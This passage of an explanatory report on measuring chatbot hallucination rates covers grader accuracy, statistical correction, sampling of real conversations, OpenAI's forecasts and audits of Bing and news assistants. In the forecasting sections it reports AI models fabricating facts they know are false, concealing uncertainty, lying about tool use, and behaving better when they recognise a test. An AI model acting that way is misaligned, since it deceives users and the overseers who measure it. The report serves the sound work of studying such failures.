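| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 54.4% | 51.6% | 18.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.8% | 53.9% | 51.8% | 19.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.1% | 53.9% | 61.7% | 28.2% | 42.0% |
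| Qwen-3-32B | 64.5% | 63.3% | 63.9% | 17.1% | 32.0% |

Mistral-7B missed nearly three quarters of the hallucinations. Gemma-3-27B caught the most, but it also flagged 155 sound answers. Larger models generally did better, though Llama-3.3-70B was an exception. A majority vote among several models did not beat the best single model, apparently because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Including the previous exchange in the conversation usually made the results worse. These models are small or old by current standards. A perfect score was also unrealistic, because the trained annotators reached an F1 of only about 74% with one another.

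Qwen-3-32B's reported rate of 32.0% is almost exactly right only because its mistakes nearly canceled out. It missed 89 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 94 sound answers. If it made mistakes at the same rates when grading a chatbot with a true error rate of 5%, it would report 19.5%.

*LLMpedia* (2026) relies on this kind of cancellation to defend its totals. A model judge had labeled 33 claims supported, 33 refuted and 33 undecided, and a human expert changed the totals to 37, 24 and 38. The supported total changed little, but the refuted total fell by over a quarter. Mistakes that cancel in a sample with equal numbers of each label may not cancel in a collection where most claims are true.

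Newer models also score higher when given evidence. Niwa and colleagues scored GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 by macro-F1, the average F1 score across their three labels. The models scored 0.55 and 0.60 from memory alone, 0.77 and 0.75 with the deciding passage in the prompt, and about 0.70 each with extracts from up to ten pages.

How a claim is presented to a grader can also affect the verdict. The open model LLM-jp-4 labeled 54% of claims true when the prompt contained the claim and the deciding passage. Adding the question and the chatbot's full answer raised this to 93%, although the instructions said to judge only the claim. The labels from GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that changing the prompt and the way the output was read raised GPT-4o's agreement with known labels from 63% to 78%.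 A tester should therefore publish the grader's name and full prompt.

Some detectors flag text that makes no factual claim. Anaokar and colleagues tried two existing detectors on their legal chatbot's conversations. Both caught at least 97% of the hallucinations, but about 70% of their flags were wrong, partly because they flagged polite phrases and questions to the user. The team's own detector once flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the chat, because the address was not in the legal documents. Removing uncheckable sentences before grading and giving the grader the whole conversation should prevent many such mistakes.

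### Users and outsiders as graders

Users can also judge their own conversations. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, asked 146 people to plan trips, meals, gifts or lessons with a chatbot and then flag hallucinations in its replies. In a second set of conversations, a language model played the user and outsiders flagged hallucinations. The rate of flagged hallucinations was significantly higher in the human users' conversations, both per reply and per conversation.

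The two sets differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show whether users notice more errors than outsiders do or simulated conversations produce fewer errors.

| | Human users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,124 | 1,856 |
| Who judged the replies | The user | An outsider |
| Chatbot's model | GPT, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek V3 | GPT only |
| Average length of a reply | 1,308 tokens | 496 tokens |
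| Average number of turns | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Specificity of questions, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The human users received replies more than two and a half times as long, which alone would raise the share of replies with an error. They also asked for details such as weather forecasts and web links, which Wang and colleagues think exposed the limits of the chatbots' knowledge. Unlike the outside judges, users know their own circumstances, but they won't flag a falsehood that they believe. Measuring how much the choice of judge matters would require the same outsiders to judge a sample of the human users' conversations without seeing the users' flags.

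### How a grader's mistakes change the rate

Two measures describe a grader's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of false answers it flags, and specificity, the share of correct answers it does not flag.

Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are false, a true rate of 5%. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% flags 400 of them. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,500 sound answers, which is 475. It therefore reports 875 false answers, or 8.75%, and 54% of its flags are wrong. This happens even though the grader is fairly accurate, because sound answers greatly outnumber false ones.

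| True rate | Rate this grader reports | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 54% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% | 9% |

This grader overstates rates of false answers below 20% and understates rates above it. It also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer cuts the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls only from 12.5% to 8.75%.

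Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can undo the distortion. The reported rate is the sum of the false answers caught and the sound answers wrongly flagged:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models.

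### When the correction fails

If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader flags false and sound answers at the same rate, so its flags contain no information and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is just above 1, small errors in the reported rate cause large errors in the corrected rate. On the *DeepFact* claims, SAFE's sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1.2, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would shift the corrected rate by about five.

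A small mistake in the specificity can also change the result a lot, particularly when errors are rare. If the specificity of the grader in the example were actually 97%, the reported rate would be 6.85%. A tester who assumed 95% would then calculate a true rate of 2.5%, half the real one. The formula can also give a negative rate. It would turn a reported rate of 4% into −1.3%, which testers usually replace with zero.

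A grader's accuracy may depend on which model's answers it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B grade biology answers from two models. The denominator of the correction formula was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. Using one model's figures to correct both models' results produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A tester comparing two chatbots should therefore measure the grader's accuracy separately on each.

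### Correcting the rate with a small human-checked sample

To estimate a machine grader's sensitivity and specificity, people have to check some of the answers it graded. They should include answers it did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones shows how many flags are wrong but not how many errors the grader missed.

The sample often has to be surprisingly large. If people check 100 false answers and 100 sound ones, the corrected rate of 5% in the example has a 95% range from 0% to about 10%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, so most of the extra checks should go to sound answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

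Human checking alone is sometimes more precise than combining it with machine grading. If people checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found 5% false, the margin of error would be plus or minus 1.4 points. Using the same 1,000 checks to estimate the machine grader's sensitivity and specificity would give a margin of plus or minus 1.9 points, even with unlimited machine grading. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven language models was accurate enough to beat human-only checking on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

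A method called prediction-powered inference uses the machine's grades only to adjust the human result. Suppose the grader flags 8.75% of all 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, people find that 5.2% are false, while the grader flags 9.0%. The grader's figures suggest that the sample contains slightly more errors than the full set, so the human figure should come down a little:

estimated rate = 5.2% + 0.45 × (8.75% − 9.0%) = 5.1%

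A weight of 0.45 minimizes the uncertainty for this grader, and a less accurate grader would get a lower weight. This weight reduces the margin of error to about 1.1 points, which would otherwise require people to check 1,500 answers instead of 1,000. In Fiedler's simulations, this method also performed better than the older formula when the grader was poor.

The method requires the human-checked answers to be a random sample of those the machine graded. Lee and colleagues show that it gives biased results if the sample comes from an older collection with a different error rate. The formula still works in that case, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

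Both methods treat the human labels as correct, but the experts' 60.8% score shows that those labels can be wrong. A tester can hide claims with known answers among the ones that people check, as Huang and colleagues did, and report how many the checkers got right.

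## Estimating a rate from real conversations

To estimate how often a deployed chatbot misleads its users, even a tester with a perfect grader needs answers that resemble the ones those users get. A list of trivia questions isn't representative, because people also ask chatbots to rewrite emails, explain homework and plan trips. The best source is production traffic, the real conversations users have with a released product. Only the company that runs the product has all of it, so outsiders have to use smaller logs whose users agreed to publication.

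### Drawing a sample

Nobody can check every answer in a large log, so the tester checks a sample. In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection. For example, a computer might pick 1,000 answers from everything the chatbot wrote in a month. The error rate in this sample will differ from the rate for the whole month only by chance, and the tester can calculate how large the difference is likely to be. The tester can't calculate this for conversations chosen because they look interesting.

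A tester can sample answers at random, or sample conversations at random and check one answer from each. The second method gives long conversations too little weight in the response-level rate, because an answer in a conversation with 20 replies is only a twentieth as likely to be chosen as one in a conversation with a single reply. If errors are more common in long chats, as Microsoft found with Bing in 2023, the estimated rate will be too low. Sampling answers directly avoids this problem.

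It also helps to sample conversations from several weeks. Williams and colleagues tracked various kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. The rate of a typical kind varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI released the next model. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the hidden instructions between releases.

A simple random sample may contain too few answers of an important kind. If 10% of a chatbot's answers concern health, law or money, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 100 of them. In a stratified sample, the tester splits the log into groups and draws a random sample from each, for example 500 high-stakes answers and 500 others. Suppose 8% of the high-stakes answers and 4% of the others contain a false claim. The raw average of 6% is too high, because high-stakes answers make up half the sample but only a tenth of the traffic.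 The tester should weight each group by its share of the traffic:

overall rate = 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 4% = 4.4%

With 500 high-stakes answers instead of 100, the margin of error for that group falls from about 5.3 percentage points to 2.4, but the margin for the overall rate rises slightly, from about 1.3 points to 1.6.

### How many answers to check

If the tester finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate (the upper 95% limit) is about 3 divided by the number of answers checked. For 300 answers, that limit is about 1%, because a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99^300 = 0.049). A user who has checked 30 answers and found no errors can rule out only rates above about 10%.

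If the tester expects some errors, the number of answers depends on the rate and on the margin of error they want:

answers needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

To measure a 5% rate to within one percentage point, the tester needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 answers. A margin of half a point would take four times as many. The formula requires a guess at the rate, which can come from a small pilot. At roughly $85 per answer, the cost of Niwa and colleagues' work, having people check 1,825 answers would cost about $155,000.

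Comparing two versions of a chatbot takes more answers than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 5% to 4%, a tester needs about 6,700 answers from each version.

Rare errors need far larger samples, because a margin of one percentage point is useless for an error that occurs in 0.3% of answers. Measuring that rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 128,000 answers, so in practice a machine has to grade them.

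These calculations assume a perfect grader (the previous section explains how to correct for an imperfect one). They also assume that the answers are independent, but two answers from the same conversation usually aren't. A chatbot that gets one question about a subject wrong is likely to get the follow-up question wrong too.

### Who is missing from the data

A large sample doesn't help if the log leaves out the people or tasks that matter. The table shows what four sources of real conversations leave out.

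| Source | Whose conversations it contains | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People who tried any of 25 language models between April and August 2023 | Anyone using a newer model |
| WildChat | People who accepted free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication | People who wanted to keep their chats private; newer models |
| OpenAI's research sample of ChatGPT traffic | Users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | Users who opted out, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files |
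| User-flagged set | Users who noticed an error and reported it | Everyone who believed a false answer |

Some of these omissions probably affect the hallucination rate. Summarizing an attached report is a common office task, and Bing's summary of Gap's financial results shows that chatbots can get it wrong. OpenAI's research sample contains no such conversations, because the software that processed the traffic could not handle attachments. It also excludes the company's Enterprise accounts, where a false figure may be particularly harmful. Rates estimated from this sample could be too high or too low for Enterprise users and people who attach files, and another million conversations from the same pool would not show which.

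### AuthenHallu and the public logs

AuthenHallu, which Ren and colleagues used to test automatic graders, also provides a hallucination rate for real conversations. It contains 400 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with two questions and two answers.

Ren and colleagues started with a million conversations. They kept only English ones with exactly two questions, each between 3 and 156 words long. They removed duplicates, harmful content and any conversation with a name blanked out for privacy, which left about 48,000. A program grouped these by the subject of the opening question. The researchers dropped groups that mainly concerned stories or computer code, because people can't easily judge such answers objectively. About 25,600 conversations in 24 groups remained. From these the researchers drew a sample of about 400, with each group contributing in proportion to its size. A group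 of 2,062 conversations, for example, supplied 2,062 / 25,600 × 400, or about 32.

Up to this point, the method is ordinary stratified sampling. But instead of drawing at random within each group, Ren and colleagues took the conversations closest to its center. The program had converted every question into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for questions with similar meanings, so the conversations near the center were the most typical of their group. Unusual questions, which may well be harder, had almost no chance of selection, and the usual margin of error does not cover the resulting bias.

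The filters also removed many questions likely to produce hallucinations. Dropping every conversation with a blanked-out name excluded many questions about real people, such as when they were born. Leaving out stories makes sense, but leaving out computer code is harder to justify, because false statements about code are hallucinations.

The annotators marked 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) as hallucinations. These came from 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%), so 88 conversations had a hallucination in both answers, compared with about 39 expected if errors were independent. Because the errors cluster, the 800 answers give only about as much precision as 510 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 4 points rather than 3.2 even if the sample were random.

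The 31.4% rate also depends on a broad definition of hallucination. Of the 251 answers, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's input and 9 with the conversation. Some answers that conflict with the input ignore the question without saying anything false, like the earlier description of amphetamines. Counting only conflicts with facts would give a rate of 19.6%.

The rate varied widely by topic.

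| Topic of the opening question | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Math and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendars | 60% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% |
| Medicine and health | 36% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Professional emails | 17% |
| Casual conversation | 14% |
| Jokes | 0% |

An average topic has only about 33 answers, so a 30% rate for one topic has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. The difference between math and casual conversation is probably real, but the one between medicine and finance may be due to chance. Because rates vary by topic, the overall rate depends on what people ask. The same models would have a higher rate in a log with more math and less casual conversation.

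These figures provide almost no evidence about ChatGPT, because OpenAI's gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo each account for only 1.25% of the conversations, or five conversations each. Vicuna-13b, a small open model from 2023, wrote the answers in 46% of them, and most of the other models were also small. The answers were short, averaging 134 tokens, or around 100 words, which lowers the response-level rate. The 31.4% is best read as a rate for mostly small models from 2023 on short, typical questions in English.

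Two other test sets are based on real conversations: WildHallucinations (2024), which asks about people, places and things, and HaluEval-Wild (2025). Ren and colleagues note that neither was designed to test hallucination detectors. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the chatbots and the questions people ask have changed.

### OpenAI's test on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI can draw on far more recent conversations than outsiders can. In August 2025 it tested four models, with web browsing turned on, using prompts it described as representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors (OpenAI, *GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The table gives the values from OpenAI's chart.

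| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The card's text gives the same results as relative reductions. For example, it reports that gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer answers with a major error than o3 did, which matches the fall from 22.0% to 4.8%.

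The model gpt-5-thinking reasons at length before it answers. The other model, gpt-5-main, is faster and, according to the card, handled most questions in ChatGPT, so a typical user at the time faced a rate closer to 11.6% than to 4.8%.

The last column shows whether a model reduced its errors by saying less. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made only 6% fewer correct claims per answer, so shorter answers can't explain much of its improvement. Gpt-5-main made 13% fewer than GPT-4o, which may explain a little of the difference between those two.

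The table also implies that gpt-5-thinking made about one incorrect claim for every three answers, assuming that OpenAI pooled the claims from all answers. But only 4.8% of answers, or about one in 21, contained a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor, or several must have occurred in the same answer. A user who cares about small details would therefore find more to correct than they would expect from the 4.8% figure.

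To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did, so they considered it good enough to use. This finding is plausible, since experts in the *DeepFact* study also missed many errors when they worked alone. But OpenAI was reviewing its own grader, and the reviewers may have been inclined to favor it.

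The 75% is also hard to interpret. At the error rates in the table, someone who marked every claim correct would be right about 87% of the time or more. OpenAI may have chosen a validation sample with many suspected errors, which would make agreement harder, but the card doesn't describe how the claims were chosen. It also omits the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so readers can't correct the rates for grading mistakes, and the number of prompts, so they can't calculate a margin of error.

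The comparison between models is more reliable than the individual rates, because the same grader judged all four. A grader that is too strict will usually be too strict with each of them, although its accuracy can differ between models.

In the card's other results, the size of the improvement varies widely with the questions used. On ChatGPT prompts, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower rate of incorrect claims than o3. On public test questions that ask for long factual answers, it made over 80% fewer errors. On the short questions of SimpleQA, without web access, its rate of wrong answers was 40% compared with o3's 46%, a reduction of only 13%. Only the result from ChatGPT prompts estimates what users of the product would notice.

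### Later versions of the test

OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025, and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI also used a classifier to pick out prompts on five subjects: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, the hallucination rate was below 1% for each. If "hallucination rate" means the share of claims that are incorrect, as it did in the GPT-5 card, the share of answers with an error could be several times higher.

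In 2026, OpenAI's published tests moved toward harder prompts. In March, it reported results for GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions and on conversations that users had flagged. eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* reports that, with web access, hallucinations fell by a relative 26.8% on the high-stakes questions and 22.5% on the flagged conversations.

The user-flagged test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. An August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), added high-stakes prompts and prompts from conversations that depend heavily on facts. The updated Sol model had roughly 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three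 sets.

OpenAI warns that these figures do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose section on hallucinations contains only the user-flagged test, repeats the warning and adds that the true rates in production should be much lower. Harder prompts make sense for comparing good models, because a test on which every model makes few errors needs a huge sample to separate them. But the results don't show users how often the better model is wrong in ordinary use.

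Published figures can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in the early afternoon and 2% by 5:20 pm. The same revision lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Anyone who cites such a rate should save a dated copy of the page.

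### Forecasting a rate before release

A company would like to know how often a new model will fail before millions of people use it. Williams and colleagues developed a method called deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with the new model. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
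2. The new model writes the next answer, with tools and settings that imitate the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI does not yet track.
4. OpenAI adds any it finds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for every category and measures how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

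Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for books about the Suez Canal and then for a quotation from one of them. The simulation keeps both requests and GPT-5.2's list of books, but GPT-5.4 answers the second request. If GPT-5.4 makes up a quotation and its reasoning shows that it knows this, the grader counts the answer under Fabricated Facts.

The simulation covers only one answer per conversation. In a real conversation, GPT-5.4 might have listed different books, and the user might then have asked something else. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

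With real prompts, the model is less likely to recognize a test and behave unusually well. An AI model asked to identify tests among transcripts classified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It classified simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All were with the versions of GPT-5 models that reason before answering. Besides the groups in the earlier table, the researchers excluded conversations by OpenAI employees and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and from other companies' products that use OpenAI's models.

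### What the forecasts got right and wrong

OpenAI published a pilot set of forecasts in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Williams and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic and finalized new forecasts on April 20, 2026. The model was already public by then, but the team did not look at the real results until the next day. The table shows the three categories most relevant to hallucination, in cases per 100,000 answers.

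| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Conceals Uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The forecast for Fabricated Facts was poor. It suggested that the rate would fall by half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the measured rate rose by 20% and was 2.5 times the forecast. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a much better estimate. Sampling error for the measured rate is only about 13 cases per 100,000, which is too small to explain the difference.

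Assuming no change would also have been more accurate than the simulation for Conceals Uncertainty, but it would have failed badly for Lying About Tools. That rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted it almost exactly. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories. Eleven categories had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those. It is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring rates precisely.

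A copying error nearly hid the failure on Fabricated Facts. The plan that the team registered before seeing the results listed GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation's forecast of 127.2 look better than assuming no change. The researchers found the error during their analysis and published the corrected comparison, in which the simulation no longer had an overall advantage.

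To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real conversations again. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the largest errors remained, so differences between the simulated product and the live one probably caused most of them. Changes in users' questions between the two models mattered less. OpenAI suspected the main problem was the software it used to generate the simulated answers, which differed from the live system's, and it has since fixed this.

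The Fabricated Facts grader may be another source of error. In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its grader for this category has lower precision, meaning a larger share of its flags are wrong. If the grader wrongly flagged one sound answer in 1,000, it would add about 100 false cases per 100,000 answers, nearly a third of GPT-5.4's measured rate of 322.3. The true rate could therefore be well below the measured one. This would not explain the gap between forecast and result, because OpenAI used the same grader for both.

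For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5 instead of with GPT-5.5's real rates, so flaws that affect both simulations partly cancel out. It predicted 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty in the new model. To check realism, it also compared the GPT-5.5 simulation with real GPT-5.5 conversations, and the rates for these kinds of misbehavior typically differed by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

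Even a very large simulation can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for the imbalance, as in the stratified example above.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace them. They drew 100,000 conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final answer, and compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

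The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. With an error of that size, a forecast of 0.30% could mean a real rate of 0.12% or 0.73%. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted, 63.9% of the time, which of two models would have the higher rate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

These results are better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Outsiders can use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common, and can run the same prompts on models from several companies. But ranking two similar models this way would be risky, since more than a third of such predictions were wrong. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, and the study checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT traffic. The forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' chatbots, or for coding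 agents, which depend on files and tools that a chat log doesn't contain.

### Why 4.8% and 0.32% measure different things

GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3 per 100,000 (0.32%) and the 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that ChatGPT's serious errors fell by more than 90% in seven months. OpenAI's December 2025 card also gives a deception rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is easy to confuse with these two figures.

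| Figure | What counts | Which answers | What the grader relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | At least one major factual error, whatever the model's reasoning | gpt-5-thinking's answers to representative ChatGPT prompts | Web search |
| 1.6% | Any of several kinds of deception, such as invented facts, false claims about tools and overconfidence | GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers in trials with real users before release | The model's reasoning |
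| 0.32% | Information presented as true although the model's reasoning indicates that it is not | GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers in the filtered ChatGPT traffic | The model's reasoning |

If a chatbot takes the wrong tax return deadline from an outdated web page, the error would count toward a rate like the 4.8% but not toward the 0.32%, because nothing in the chatbot's reasoning indicates that the date is wrong. Most ordinary hallucinations are probably like this.

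Conversely, a chatbot may fail to find the page number of a quotation, decide in its reasoning to make one up, and present it as real. A grader who reads the reasoning will probably flag this as a fabricated fact. But a wrong page number is a minor error, and if the invented number happens to be right, there is no factual error.

Subtracting 0.32% from 4.8% therefore does not give the rate of honest mistakes. To find that rate, OpenAI would have to grade the same answers both ways and count those with a major error but no sign of fabrication in the reasoning.

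## Testing live chatbots with a fixed set of questions

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's or Microsoft's logs, but they can question a chatbot themselves. An auditor chooses a list of questions in advance, puts them to one or more chatbots and scores every answer by the same rules. The result is an error rate for those questions on the dates they were asked.

### Early audits of Bing Chat

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) tested whether the links in Bing Chat's answers supported the text around them. People judged answers from Bing Chat and three competitors on citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

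| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

Bing had the most reliable links of the four, but about 41% of its statements lacked full support, though they were not necessarily false. A user who checked only a few links would therefore have overestimated how well the whole answer was supported. Bing's recall ranged from 49% to 74% across groups of questions, while its precision stayed between 87% and 93%.

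AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023), two nonprofits, looked for false statements instead. From August 21 to October 2, 2023, they asked Bing Chat about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all held that October. The questions covered candidates, polls and how to vote, and some asked whom to vote for if one cared about a subject such as the environment. The team collected answers with browsers set up for the research. Experts from each place coded the results of more than 1,000 prompts, according to AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections*.

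One third of the answers contained factual errors, although an AlgorithmWatch press release gives the figure as "nearly 30%." The errors included wrong election dates, outdated candidates and invented scandals. AlgorithmWatch reported that one Bing answer on September 12 put the Bavarian party Freie Wähler at 4% in recent polls, when forecasts that day ranged from 12% to 17%.

Bing also evaded the question 40% of the time, according to the researchers' statement in DT Next's *Microsoft’s Bing Chat made up false scandals about EU elections*. If the one-third figure is a share of all answers and no evasive answer contained an error, more than half of the answers that addressed the question were wrong. The Decoder's *Microsoft unable or unwilling to fix Bing Chat misinformation issues, says AlgorithmWatch* (2023) reports that AlgorithmWatch also criticized Bing for inconsistent answers and called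 Microsoft "unable or unwilling" to fix the problems.

Aljamaan and Malki (2024) gave six chatbots, including Bing and ChatGPT, the same ten medical prompts and asked for ten references each time. Their Reference Hallucination Score rates each reference on six bibliographic items, such as the title, and on its relevance to the prompt. A higher score is worse. Bing and ChatGPT 3.5 both scored 11, Perplexity scored 7, and the research tools Elicit and SciSpace scored 1. Google's Bard produced no references.

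The score covers more than invented references. Of the 500 references from the other five chatbots, 308 failed on relevance and 169 had a hallucinated title, so at least 139 failed on relevance without having a hallucinated title. Some of these may be real articles on the wrong subject, which are unhelpful but aren't false statements. The difference between Bing and ChatGPT was not statistically significant, though ten prompts are too few to show that the two were equally reliable.

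### Designing an audit

One of the largest recent audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Other auditors can learn from their decisions, both good and bad.

The broadcasters began with real searches by their audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" From a long list, they chose the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had published something on, without considering difficulty. This is better than making up questions, because someone looking for errors will tend to make up hard ones. But people may phrase questions differently in a chat than in a search box.

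The wording of the questions also affects the results. The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible," which few ordinary users would type. They also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep chatbots off their websites. Both steps helped them see how chatbots treat their journalism, but made the test less like everyday use. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which tested models on questions about British public services, found that giving a model examples to follow made its answers shorter and less accurate. An auditor who wants to measure the error rate in everyday use should leave such additions out of the prompts.

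Next, the auditor has to choose between the consumer app and the programming interface, or API, through which software sends questions to a model. An API makes it easy to ask thousands of questions and usually lets the auditor specify the model version, but it leaves out the app's hidden instructions and may handle search differently. An API test can show which of two models makes more errors, but measuring the accuracy of the answers ChatGPT users get requires testing the app. The broadcasters used the free apps with their default settings, since this is probably what most people see.

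The account can affect the answers if the product remembers past conversations or stores the user's standing instructions. It's safest to use a new account with memory off and open a new chat for each question. The auditor should also record the country and language. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (October 2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 32% of questions about voting in the US ended in a refusal, an error or no answer when asked in Spanish, compared with 14% when the same questions were asked in English.

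Testers need to record whether the chatbot searched the web for each answer, because search can affect how often it declines to answer as well as what it says. EBU and BBC cite research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after adopting web search. NewsGuard thought this was one reason they were repeating more false claims about the news.

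Testers also need to record the date of each answer, especially when the facts have recently changed. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer.

Scorers should not know which product wrote an answer, because they may be harsher on one they dislike. The broadcasters removed the products' names before 271 journalists scored the answers, though an answer's style can still reveal which product wrote it. Blind scoring also doesn't remove a bias against chatbots in general, and news organizations have an interest in the outcome because chatbots may be taking readers away from their websites.

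Project staff rechecked every significant problem the journalists had reported. This removes unfounded complaints but doesn't find errors the journalists missed, so an auditor should also recheck a random sample of the answers that scorers marked as sound.

Finally, the auditor should publish the questions, the full answers and the scores, so that the companies and other researchers can dispute individual judgments. However, a chatbot may do better on questions whose answers are public.

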